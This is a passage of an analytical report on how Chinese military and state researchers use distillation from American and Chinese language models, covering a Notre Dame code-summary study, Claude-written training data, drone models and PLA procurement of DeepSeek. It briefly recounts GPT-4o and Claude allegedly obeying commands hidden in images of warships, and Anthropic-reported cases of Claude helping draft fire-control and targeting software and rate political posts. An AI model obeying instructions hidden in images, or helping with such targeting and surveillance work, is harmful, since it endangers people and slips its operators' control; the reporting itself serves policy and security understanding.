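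Training the largest jam model on the full set took 10.5 hours on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX A5000, a professional graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Training StarCoder on the smallest set took 28 hours. Su and McMillan estimated that the full set would take 14 days, so they did not train StarCoder on it. StarCoder's advantage was even smaller on a second measure, which compares the meaning of two summaries rather than their words.

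The jam model's earlier training also mattered. Su and McMillan tried three models that had no earlier training on Java, and none scored above 25.4, though their much smaller size accounts for some of the difference. GPT-3.5's summaries alone were not enough to train a good student model, and anyone repeating the experiment would also need jam, which was free to download, or a similar model.

### How close the copy came to GPT-3.5

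Two good summaries can use different words, so a METEOR score of 44.8 doesn't necessarily mean that the jam model's summaries are poor. For one method, a programmer would learn much the same from GPT-3.5's summary, "reads the next byte from a buffer and returns the corresponding character", as from the jam model's, "reads a character from a buffer".

Su and McMillan therefore recruited 15 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research, and showed them summaries by both models without saying which was which. The participants preferred GPT-3.5's summary 52 percent of the time and jam's 46 percent, and were undecided the rest of the time. Their average ratings of the two models' summaries for accuracy, completeness and concision differed by less than a tenth of a point.

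The study covered 450 methods. If each received one answer, a gap of 52 to 46 percent would appear about one time in five even among people with no preference. But Su and McMillan then gave 150 of the methods to five new participants, who chose GPT-3.5 by 56 to 43 percent, so its summaries were probably a little better.

The two groups agreed on only 59 percent of the methods they both judged. People choosing at random in these proportions would agree about half the time, which means that much of the result depended on personal taste. In one case, GPT-3.5 listed everything that a method stores in a database, including a user ID, a category and a minimum bid. The participant preferred the jam model's summary, which said only "with specified parameters" instead.

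The direct comparison of 52 to 46 percent is better evidence that jam came close to GPT-3.5 than the finding of "no significant difference" in ratings. The judges' ratings for accuracy, completeness and concision also did not differ significantly when they preferred the models trained on GPT-3.5's summaries by 71 to 24 percent, so the ratings could miss a difference that was obvious in a side-by-side comparison. Neither the Chinese abstract nor the sentence that Cheung quotes includes the 52 to 46 percent result.

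Su and McMillan's results also apply only to short descriptions of Java methods. They did not test whether jam could write code, find errors in it or explain how the parts of a large program fit together.

### What the unit may have done

Su and McMillan released their code, GPT-3.5's summaries and the finished models on the public websites GitHub and Hugging Face. They posted the study in August 2023 and presented it at a software engineering conference in California in October 2024. The Chinese paper appeared in its journal's fourth issue of 2025, so its authors had ample time to find the American work.

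They may have repeated the whole American experiment, including the requests to OpenAI, perhaps with different code. They may have downloaded GPT-3.5's summaries and trained their own student model on them, which would have taken less than a day on one good workstation. Or the paper may largely restate the American study and include little new work.

The Chinese abstract is consistent with all three. You et al. write that they used "example output generated by GPT-3.5", but do not say who requested it. They name no programming language or military software.

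Cost would not have stopped the unit from querying GPT-3.5 itself. If each method took 200 tokens and each summary 30, 2.15 million summaries would have cost about $770 at the prices OpenAI charged for the GPT-3.5 model in the Xidian study. But a PLA unit that sent two million requests to an American company would have risked drawing attention to itself, and it had little reason to take that risk when the summaries were already on Hugging Face.

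The Chinese team therefore seems more likely to have reused the American data than to have queried GPT-3.5 itself. However, the main evidence is the matching text, and the team could have copied the abstract and still run its own experiment. The results could also match because both teams used the same method, though this would not explain the shared wording.

The full Chinese text would probably settle the question, but it is not freely available. A Chinese magazine site has the abstract of the paper by You and colleagues and one sentence of the body, but the remaining 15,134 characters are not shown. A reader with access could check where the summaries came from and how many there were. If the paper also reports 2.15 million Java methods and a METEOR score of 44.77, the unit almost certainly took its numbers from Notre Dame. A different programming language or a set of the unit's own programs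 would point to new work.

How the unit got the summaries affects how to classify the case. Cheung discusses the paper among examples of PLA-linked institutions that "intentionally abuse distillation". If the unit sent its own requests to OpenAI, that description may be fair, because the unit may have broken OpenAI's terms. If it downloaded the summaries, an American university had done the distilling, for civilian research and partly with public money, and the unit did not need to become OpenAI's customer or accept its terms.

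In either case the student model learned from GPT-3.5, so the unit did use GPT-3.5's output. It remains unproven that the unit got anything directly from OpenAI.

### Secrecy as a reason to want a local copy

Reuters's account of the unit's motive rests on a passage that also has an American original. Su and McMillan wrote that sending code to a company such as OpenAI means a "loss of custody" that many organisations cannot accept. Once the code is on someone else's computers, its owner can't be sure who reads it or how long it stays there. You and colleagues make the same point in nearly the same words, also about organisations in general, so the passage is weak evidence of the unit's own motive.

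The motive is still plausible. Source code for a command system could show an opponent how the system works and where it is vulnerable, so a PLA unit has far more reason than most companies to keep its code on its own computers. Civilian researchers have a milder form of the same concern. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and improving knowledge distillation for pre-trained code models*, list data privacy among the reasons to shrink code models enough to run on a programmer's own machine.

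Distillation solves this problem because the teacher model does not need the secret code. OpenAI receives only public Java methods, and the student model processes the secret code on the owner's own computer.

The student model was trained only on public code, so it may summarise military software poorly. That software may use other programming languages, or names and abbreviations that a model trained on ordinary Java projects can't interpret. The owner can't fix this by having GPT-3.5 summarise the secret code, because the arrangement is meant to avoid sharing that code.

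However, the owner could train the student further on examples labelled by its own staff. In a civilian project described in *Which Code Statements Implement Privacy Behaviors in Android Applications?* (2025), researchers had people mark the statements in Android apps that deal with private data, then fine-tuned jam on 1,951 marked methods. A few programmers could label that many within weeks. According to *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code* (2026), there is now also a version of jam for C, a language common in equipment and operating systems.

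Doing all this would give a unit a useful tool for its programmers. If Reuters is right that Unit 96941 does intelligence and cyber work, the tool could also help it read other people's programs more quickly. Nothing in the abstract suggests that the unit intended this use, or that it ever used the model on real software.

### Know-how from open publication

Su and McMillan's paper gives the size of the student model, the training settings, the length of each run and the options that did not work. They found, for example, that a model of 38 million parameters is too small, that StarCoder is hardly worth the computing power it needs, and that GPT-3.5's summaries make better training material than programmers' comments. They needed dozens of training runs and several rounds of human judging to learn this, but someone who starts from their results can go straight to the version that worked best.

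Academic researchers publish such details so that others can check and build on their work, and this openness has kept jam in use for other studies. It also means OpenAI cannot control who learns from the answers. In this case a university made the requests, and by 2025 the answers had been on a public website for well over a year.

If the unit did rely on this material, GPT-3.5 may also appear as the teacher model in its 2025 paper only because Su and McMillan had used it in 2023, rather than because of the publication delays that Cheung describes. In that case, we couldn't infer from the choice of GPT-3.5 which newer models the unit could access.

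The case is good evidence that Chinese military researchers draw technical insight from American work, whichever method the unit used. It was much less useful as a way to close a gap. At best, the unit had a model that described code about as well as GPT-3.5, which was already several generations old. A private copy of GPT-3.5 was also becoming less necessary, because the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would fit easily on the graphics card that jam needs.

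## Claude-written training data, and small models for drones and ships

In a 2025 paper in an electronics journal, Yin Zhaoyu, Song Wen'ai and Liu Honghao of North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to write training examples for a small model that sorts texts into categories. According to Cheung, they proposed it for "social media monitoring and content moderation systems".

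The title of the paper describes a strategy for low-resource text classification on limited hardware. "Low-resource" means that there are few labelled examples to learn from. A website that wants to catch a new kind of fraud, for instance, may have only a few dozen posts that its staff have marked as fraudulent. A large model can make up for the shortage by inventing more. The usual procedure goes like this:

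1. The researchers choose a label, such as "fraud", and describe it to the large model.
2. The large model writes many different posts that fit the label.
3. The researchers do the same for every other label, including "harmless".
4. They train the small model to predict the label from the post.

In the Notre Dame experiment, the Java code was real and GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions. With invented posts, the researchers choose a label $y$ and the teacher model generates a text $x$ to match it, sampling from $p(x \mid y)$. The student model learns the reverse, $q(y \mid x)$, to predict the label from the text.

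*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study by Slovak and Czech researchers, treats this as a form of distillation. The researchers had one large model write examples in 11 languages for four classification tasks, and concluded that large models are more useful for writing training data than for classifying.

Yin and colleagues called their method "multi-objective knowledge distillation". The term normally means that the student model is trained on several goals at once, such as predicting the right label and matching another model's probabilities. Claude could not have supplied those probabilities, because Anthropic's API returns only text. If matching probabilities was one of the goals, a second model must have supplied them, perhaps a medium-sized one trained on Claude's examples.

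Cheung does not report how many examples Claude wrote, which small model was trained on them, what hardware the model ran on or how accurate it was. Judging whether Claude's examples helped would also require the accuracy of the same model trained without them.

Money was probably no obstacle. Anthropic charged $1.25 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model of its generation, so 10,000 posts of 100 tokens each would have cost $1.25. Claude 3 Opus, the frontier model of the same generation, cost 60 times as much. Like the team at Xidian, this team learned from a cheap American model rather than the best one.

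Posts invented by Claude have a weakness as training data for monitoring social media, because Chinese internet users often avoid censorship with code words. For example, "river crab" sounds like the Chinese word for "harmony" and refers to censorship. Claude may be able to write posts with old code words, but it cannot use one that users invented last week. A classifier trained mainly on Claude's posts would probably work better on standard categories, such as insults and spam, than on new code words.

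### Was this defence research?

The only military link in Cheung's account of the classifier is North University of China's roots in the ordnance industry. He mentions no military co-author, sponsor or intended use. His notes are misplaced, so he cites Yin's paper for work on removing watermarks by researchers from the PLA's cyber arm, which could lead a reader to mistake Yin for a military author.

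Civilian researchers in China use the same technique. In *Enhancing Small Model Performance in Educational Classification Tasks through Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 as teachers for BERT models of three sizes, to classify educational material more cheaply.

The interest in monitoring also predates Claude. In January 2023, two months before Anthropic released its first Claude model, Ye, Shao and colleagues (2023) at Kunming University of Science and Technology published *Knowledge distillation of news text classification based on BERT-CNN*. They wrote that sorting news matters for controlling public opinion and for predicting what users will say and do. They distilled BERT into a model with about 1/82 as many parameters, which lost about 2 percent of BERT's performance. BERT is also American, but Google had made it freely available years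 earlier.

A Chinese team with enough labelled text can therefore build a small classifier without Claude. Claude's contribution was to write the text, and by 2025 several Chinese models could have done that too.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not allow access to Claude from China, and warned that distilled models can lose the original model's safeguards. How the researchers reached Claude is unknown. They could have used a foreign account or a reseller, for example.

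Later events showed that the ban on access is hard to enforce. In September 2026 the company published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two military cases from it:

- One user posed as a supplier to the American defence sector. Claude helped this user draft the specification for a system that decides when to fire at an incoming torpedo, along with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Anthropic believes the user was connected with a Chinese arms maker that wanted to develop the system for the PLA Navy.
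- A defence researcher in China used Claude to write about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for attacking air defences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts as targets. At one point its standard scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan, including Patriot missile batteries and a command bunker.

Anthropic's attributions rest on data that outsiders cannot check. If the attributions are right, these users got far more from Claude than Yin and colleagues did, since a small classifier cannot write a fire-control specification. But the cases aren't typical, as Anthropic points out, and neither the specification nor the software is evidence that a weapon works.

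The warning about lost safeguards applies only partly to the classifier. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a chatbot distilled from it may not learn to refuse them. This doesn't matter for a classifier, which only attaches labels and can't refuse anything. But Anthropic still loses oversight of the work.

That oversight can matter. In another case from the September report, the Chinese government had Claude itself rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and pick possible targets for what the government called "control", according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). A religious affairs intelligence office in China also replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Claude's safeguards had not prevented this work, but Anthropic found and stopped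 it.

Yin and colleagues propose a narrower use, content moderation, and may have meant only removing spam and threats, as every large website does. But the same small model could rate political posts if someone trained it on different labels. It would also be cheap to run, whereas having Claude 3 Haiku read 100 million posts of 100 tokens each would cost $2,500.

### A 77-kilobyte model for drones

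Reuters also describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image model for drones. Reuters does not give the title, but the description fits *Fusion of visible and infrared images of ground targets*, by Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) of the university's College of Intelligence Science in Changsha.

A drone often carries an ordinary camera, which shows shapes and surfaces, and an infrared camera, which shows heat, such as that of a warm engine under a camouflage net. Fusion combines the two pictures into one. Tong and colleagues say existing fusion programs are too large and slow for a drone's computer.

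Distillation suits the task because no correct fused picture exists to learn from. The student model receives the same two pictures as the teacher and learns to reproduce the teacher's result. Tong and colleagues describe the teacher only as a "pre-existing fusion model". It was almost certainly not a chatbot, because the student has to learn to produce an image, and written answers from Claude or GPT would be of little use for that.

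The student is a version of DenseNet, a network design that researchers from Cornell, Tsinghua and Facebook published in 2017. Its developers can set its depth (the number of layers) and its width (the number of patterns each layer detects). Width has the larger effect on size. In an ordinary layer, every pattern draws on all those in the previous layer, so halving the width leaves about a quarter of the parameters.

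The finished model takes up 77 kilobytes. If each parameter takes the usual four bytes, it has about 20,000 parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1. The 77-kilobyte model fuses a pair of images in 0.95 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so a processor 20 times slower than the one in the test would still keep up.

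These figures do not show how much distillation achieved, because the abstract gives no size or speed for the teacher and describes the student's pictures as good without giving a score. It also does not name the processor, which might have been a desktop graphics card. The model only improves the picture, so a person or another program still has to find the target in it.

### Target recognition without a data link

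The other military case in Reuters's review is a 2026 study from the Academy of Military Sciences. Its researchers simulated maritime operations and ran target recognition on tactical hardware, meaning computers that a unit can take into the field. Reuters doesn't name a teacher model or compare size, speed and accuracy before and after compression. Targets are also usually easier to recognise in simulated pictures than in real ones, which contain glare, spray and fishing boats.

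A small model is useful to a military because it can run on the drone itself. A drone that relies on a model in a data centre has to send its video out by radio and wait for the answer. An opponent can jam the link, and the signal can give away the drone's position. Even a working link causes a delay. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels ten metres in half a second, and the target may be moving too.

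Running the large model on the drone itself would solve the communication problem, but it would take too much power. One data-centre processor can draw 700 watts, several times what a small camera drone needs to stay in the air. A large warship could carry such processors, so at sea compression matters most for unmanned boats, helicopters and missiles.

Another drawback of large models for this job is that they may obey commands hidden in images. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, one of the Seven Sons, hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude allegedly obeyed them, according to Cheung. An opponent could paint such a command on a ship's deck. A small recognition model cannot follow written instructions, so this trick would fail, although other camouflage may still fool it.

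But a small model recognises only the targets it was trained on. If a new type of missile launcher appears, its developers have to add it, and a network trained only on the new target tends to lose its ability to recognise the old ones. *Multi-stage distillation for incremental detection of time-sensitive targets in UAV images* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering, addresses this problem for targets that may soon move or disappear. In this kind of training, the teacher is normally the earlier version of the same model. The new version learns the new target and is also trained to match the earlier version's results on the old ones. This kind of distillation preserves a model's own knowledge and doesn't use a rival's model.

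### Where the teachers came from

Civilian work on drones follows the same pattern. *Precision and Efficiency in Dam Crack Inspection* (2024) cut parts out of a model that finds cracks in dams, then used the original model as a teacher to recover the lost accuracy. The smaller model had 725,000 parameters and scored 80.4 percent on mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding the cracks and penalises false alarms.

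*RDR-KD* (2024), from Beijing Institute of Technology, where half of ChatBIT's authors worked, used distillation to help a small model detect objects in drone pictures. The small model's precision rose by a useful but modest 3.3 percent overall and 2.9 percent on small objects, which matter because a car seen from high up may cover only a few pixels.

If Anthropic and OpenAI blocked every Chinese user, the dam inspectors would still have their teacher model, and the Rocket Force researchers presumably would too. Tong and colleagues' unnamed teacher model may have come from an American university, but researchers who have already downloaded a fusion model can keep using it. The clearest American contribution to this work is published research, including the original paper on distillation by Hinton and colleagues.

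American frontier models could still help with such projects without being distilled. An engineer with access to Claude can have it write the software that trains and compresses a small model, much as the researcher in Anthropic's report had it write targeting software. The small model would then learn nothing from Claude's answers, and no American model would be listed among its teacher models. There is no evidence that this happened in the drone and maritime studies, but such help would be easy to miss.

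### State support for small models

The Chinese government also wants efficient models. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy, which calls for faster research into more efficient ways to train and run models. Small models are less affected by export controls, because they run on chips that Chinese companies can make or still buy.

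Military researchers working on related techniques receive public money. The National Natural Science Foundation of China and Shaanxi province's research programme both funded the study by Cheng and colleagues. Such grants also pay for much ordinary science, so they are weak evidence of a central plan to put small models on weapons.

State-owned companies have a commercial market for the same work. The street-camera models from CETC's smart-city institute can pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. Jamming is seldom a problem for police cameras, but a city with thousands of them needs much less network capacity if each one analyses its own pictures. Cheung adds that CETC's 30th Research Institute has used the same techniques to build tools for collecting intelligence and tracing cyberattacks. However, the paper he cites is a survey of how others use language models in that field, so it is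 better evidence that the institute is interested in such tools than that it has built them.

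## The turn to DeepSeek and other Chinese models

In 2024, a Chinese military laboratory that wanted a language model on its own network could download Llama, which was foreign, or a Chinese model, which Chinese engineers often thought weaker than the best American ones. DeepSeek changed this choice by publishing the weights of two much stronger models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The first PLA and arms-industry purchasing documents to mention DeepSeek appeared in February 2025. By late May, such documents mentioned DeepSeek much more often than other Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

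### Patents from 2024

Before then, Chinese defence researchers mixed American and Chinese models. For the Recorded Future study of military intelligence, Haver examined patent applications and purchasing records as well as articles. In one application, from December 2024, the Academy of Military Sciences' information research centre describes how to fine-tune a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. The application mentions Llama, BLOOM (an open model from the international BigScience project) and three Chinese model families, ChatGLM, Qwen and Baichuan. Its first listed inventor, Geng Guotong, had helped to build ChatBIT on Llama.

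Such lists don't show which models the inventors used, because patent applicants often list every example they can think of to broaden the patent's coverage. In September 2024 the Academy's Systems Engineering Institute applied to patent a way of summarising intelligence with a large model and smaller ones. Its application mentions ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, but also Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which the institute cannot have used because Google DeepMind never released them to the public.

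Two other applications name specific American models. In June 2024 the Academy's War Research Institute proposed fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's "GPT-3.5 Turbo interface" to turn news of political and economic events into data for strategic analysis. In October the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) applied to patent a system for processing satellite images, and its application repeatedly names two of Meta's models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B.

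In an August 2024 purchasing notice, a research institute of China's state shipbuilding company asked for a tool that would score large models' answers through an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology, but it may have meant only OpenAI's format for sending requests. Many other suppliers, including DeepSeek, accept the same format so that customers can switch to them easily.

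Arms companies were also building on Chinese models by then. In October 2024 a NORINCO research academy applied to patent an intelligence model based on ChatGLM, which Zhipu had developed with Tsinghua University. The academy wanted to fine-tune it on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical studies of weapons and public material, with military specialists checking the examples. Yuanting, the company behind the Tianji model, had included Llama in its software in 2023, but its intelligence chatbot ran on ChatGLM. In September 2024 Yuanting applied to patent a method for fine-tuning a military model from Qwen.

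DeepSeek therefore sped up a change that had already begun. Some of these teams had chosen Chinese models when American ones were clearly better.

### How often PLA notices mention DeepSeek

Several groups have since looked for Chinese models in PLA purchasing documents. Reuters (2025) investigated military uses of DeepSeek in October, drawing partly on the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) followed with two studies in 2026. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined requests for proposals, the documents in which the PLA invites companies to offer a product. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) gave examples from more recent documents.

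| Source | Sample | Period | Result for DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haver | PLA and arms-industry purchasing records | To late May 2025 | Over 150 references |
| Reuters | Hundreds of papers, patents and purchasing records | Mostly the two years to October 2025 | A dozen PLA tenders from 2025, against one for Qwen |
| Jamestown Foundation | Several hundred PLA tenders | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of documents |
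| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023 and 2024 | No count by model |
| McFaul and Bresnick | Thousands of AI-related documents | Three years to April 2026 | Examples, but no count |

Adding these numbers together could count the same notice more than once, because the samples may overlap. Some of the 150 references are also to the same documents. Reuters counted only tenders its reporters had seen, and could not verify all of those in the Jamestown study.

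Notices about DeepSeek are a small share of the PLA's procurement notices. The PLA's purchasing website carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Even a hundred about DeepSeek in six months would be about one in 45,000, though most of the others presumably have nothing to do with AI.

Probasco and colleagues' sample ends at the close of 2024, too early to measure the turn to DeepSeek, but it does show how the PLA buys AI. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. They conclude that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. Many of the later notices about DeepSeek are probably for similar projects.

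Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts in the Jamestown study, perhaps because they adapt faster than state companies. This fits CSET's earlier finding that firms with no reported state ownership won 764 AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, more than state companies or research institutes. One of the largest winners in the Jamestown study was 100 Trust, a private company from the coal-mining province of Shanxi that sells computers with Huawei chips. Its military and aerospace contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), were for hardware. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so the PLA mainly has to pay for computers and for adapting the model.

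### What the PLA asked for

McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for very different kinds of work:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, that would use DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
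- One request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles with DeepSeek's help.
- Another was for a DeepSeek model to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

Later notices name more Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, summarises the report. It describes a PLA plan from May for software development on an internal network with no internet connection. The plan specified four Chinese model families: DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models. In January the PLA had looked for servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system. In July it wanted either Qwen or DeepSeek to help write medical records and support doctors' decisions.

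The committees also found a 10 July notice for a cyber range with DeepSeek. It contains the same two phrases about attack and penetration as the Anhui notice. The two notices may describe separate facilities, or the PLA may have advertised one project twice.

In most of these notices, DeepSeek or Qwen would do office work, translate or help people plan. Armed forces have a great deal of paperwork, and existing language models do these tasks fairly well.

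### From requests to use

Purchase requests show what PLA units wanted to buy, but there is much less evidence of what they use, and it comes mainly from people with a reason to promote the product. Haver found three likely purchases or attempted purchases of generative AI for intelligence work, and 15 possible ones. None of the descriptions of the three likely cases mentions DeepSeek.

The best evidence comes from TRS, a listed Chinese data company. In April 2024, well before V3 made DeepSeek famous, TRS based its own model, Tuotian, on a DeepSeek model. It then built a version for analysing public sources, whose customers, according to its annual report, included "multiple defense departments", the PLA's National Defense University and NUDT. Misleading investors is risky for a listed company, so the claim is more believable than an advertisement, but it doesn't show how many officers use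 the model or whether it helps them.

In 2025 the head of the science committee at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, said that his team was using DeepSeek. He praised its potential for aeronautical research. This is an ordinary use of a chatbot by engineers and does not mean that DeepSeek is installed on the aircraft.

In February 2025, NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that it says can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters reports that DeepSeek powers it. DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier, so NORINCO probably added a DeepSeek model to an existing design. It is unclear what the model does. A vehicle at that speed covers 14 metres a second, and small, fast programs normally do the steering. A language model could more easily interpret an officer's spoken order or plan a route.

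Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the numbers look odd. The system would have spent less than five milliseconds on each scenario, far too little for DeepSeek to write even a short assessment, so a conventional simulation probably did most of the calculation. The 48-hour figure gives human planners only about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to plan a battle.

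Other military uses remain proposals. Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, applied to patent a way of using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack other drones and light aircraft. The House committees identified no live cyber operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Most police projects are still trials, according to the Jamestown Foundation, and officers mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents.

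### Why PLA writers prefer Chinese models

Chinese writers emphasise control over the technology more than any other reason for turning to DeepSeek. They describe its success as a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty", which means depending less on Western technology and having more control over important digital systems. An American company cannot switch off a model that has already been downloaded, as Meta found with Llama, but it can stop publishing new versions. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the PLA.

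Secrecy is a reason to run a model locally, but the model need not be Chinese. NORINCO's academy could not have sent secret agents' reports to OpenAI, but it could have used them to train Llama on a closed network. DeepSeek gave institutions a strong model that they could run on such a network. The Aiwu team had settled for a model with six billion parameters because its hardware was limited, whereas a military centre with enough processors can now install R1.

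Chinese models are also trained on more Chinese text. The Aiwu team's main complaint about Llama was that it had been trained on too little. But none of the Chinese models comes with enough military knowledge. The Academy's information research centre wrote in its patent application that general models lack the understanding and judgement needed for military intelligence. Haver thinks the PLA is therefore prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence work.

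Political reliability matters too. Chinese regulators want generative AI to follow the Communist Party's line, and police researchers had warned that ChatGPT might not. Haver expects developers in the PLA and the arms industry to make their models ideologically compliant so that the PLA is more likely to adopt them.

PLA researchers also give technical reasons, which are less convincing. Li Wei and colleagues at NUDT wrote that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than systems like GPT-4, with equal accuracy. OpenAI has not published how much energy it used to train GPT-4, so the 40 percent figure can only be an estimate. The saving also matters little to an army that downloads the finished model, because DeepSeek has already trained it.

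In another paper, Ma Yuexuan and colleagues say DeepSeek is about one eighth the size of GPT-4. The Jamestown Foundation concludes from this that it can run on smaller platforms such as drones. The full R1 is too large for that. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes of memory even at one byte each, which requires nine data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes apiece. A drone could carry one of the small models distilled from R1, but these are much less capable.

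A better technical argument for DeepSeek is that, according to PLA researchers, it made advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's processors, which are less powerful than the best American ones. If they are right, the PLA could run a strong model even if it could no longer buy Nvidia chips.

### Doubts about DeepSeek

Institutions that recommend DeepSeek also criticise it. Experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy consider R1 too large for small vehicles and aircraft. According to the Jamestown account, they prefer the "more compact" V3 for these platforms but warn that its reasoning is shallower and that it sometimes proposes dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

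V3 is no smaller than R1, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The error is either the experts' or the Jamestown summary's. R1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and V3 usually does not. The warning about target assignments matters more, because a commander with only seconds to decide may simply accept the model's assignments.

Chinese defence institutes that tested DeepSeek found that its response times varied and that its results were hard to reproduce on an overloaded network. Their tests were also small, so they could miss frequent failures. For example, a model that fails to give a good plan one time in five would still pass all of ten trials about 11 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues had complained in 2024 that there were no agreed tests for military models, and a better model did not solve that problem.

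Open weights also create security risks. Some Chinese analysts fear leaks and manipulation, and an opponent can download the same DeepSeek model and search for inputs that confuse it. Li and colleagues recommend verification, hidden marks for tracing copies and stricter login checks. These measures could protect a military version of the model, but anyone could still study the public one.

Political reliability also has a drawback. Haver points out that a model trained on ideologically biased intelligence reports will very likely write biased reports. Pressure to conform already distorts the work of Chinese intelligence services, which reportedly tend to assume the worst about foreigners. A compliant model could strengthen that tendency and lead Beijing to overreact in a crisis.

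### American chips and a Llama with a Chinese name

The PLA still depends on American technology, even though it has adopted Chinese models. Reuters found that researchers at NUDT and the Seven Sons mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips in 35 patent applications from the previous two years, and Huawei's Ascend chips in only 15. Washington had banned exports of the A100 to China in 2022, but Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had bought theirs before the ban. Many of the PLA's purchasing notices now require domestic technology, so the balance may have changed.

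Work with Chinese models can still rely on American technology. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are under export controls. It planned to use them with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

"DeepSeek-70B" almost certainly refers to the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Despite the Chinese name, a PLA laboratory that requested it was therefore probably asking for an American model with added Chinese training, to run on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick mention the model without discussing its origin, and the laboratory may not have considered it either.

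This is a stronger link to American technology than distillation would be, because the weights came from Meta. DeepSeek disclosed this link. Most of the notices mention only "DeepSeek", which could mean V3, R1, a Qwen student or a Llama student, so it is unclear from them how common such cases are.

### Protecting Chinese models from copying

By 2026 Chinese military researchers were also worried that others might copy Chinese models. In January, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University published a study of "data-free distillation" as a threat to these models and proposed masking what a model's outputs reveal.

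Copying a model usually requires suitable examples. Copying a program that recognises warships, for instance, would take many pictures of warships, and the PLA can keep its own pictures secret. *Robust Privacy* (2026), a paper on privacy in AI, explains that in data-free distillation the copier makes up the inputs instead. Keeping the training data secret then offers less protection.

Masking makes each answer less informative. In the earlier BMW example, the teacher model's owner could round its probabilities to whole percentages, which would leave 100 for "BMW" and 0 for both wrong labels. An ordinary user would lose almost nothing, but someone copying the model could no longer see which wrong label had the higher probability.

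This makes copying harder but does not prevent it. A student model can still learn from the labels alone if the copier asks enough questions, and *Robust Privacy* notes that masking individual answers does not directly counter copying that combines many of them. Chatbots are harder to protect because the useful information is in the text that the customer wants to read. The owner could hide the chain of thought, but then officers could not check the reasoning behind a recommendation. PLA analysts already complain that they cannot see how these models reach decisions.

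Masking is also pointless for the public versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. It is less necessary for a model on an isolated network, because outsiders cannot query it. Masking seems most useful for Chinese models that companies offer online without publishing the weights, and perhaps for military models on equipment that an enemy might capture.

The study shows that some PLA researchers now think Chinese models are worth protecting, but one academic paper does not establish a change of policy. There are other signs of a change. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. They also cite an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos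 Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. With models this capable, Beijing has more to lose from others copying them than it did in 2023.

### American models at one remove

A PLA unit that runs DeepSeek or Qwen on its own computers needs no account with an American company and sends it no questions. But McFaul and Bresnick point to reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies distilled American models. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse DeepSeek and Alibaba of this in a joint advisory from September. If they are right, some of what Claude and GPT had learned could have reached the PLA inside a Chinese model, without any military researcher contacting Anthropic or OpenAI. Whether that would amount to indirect use of American models depends on what the Chinese companies took and how much it improved their models.

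## The 2026 dispute over Kimi K3 and copying by Chinese companies

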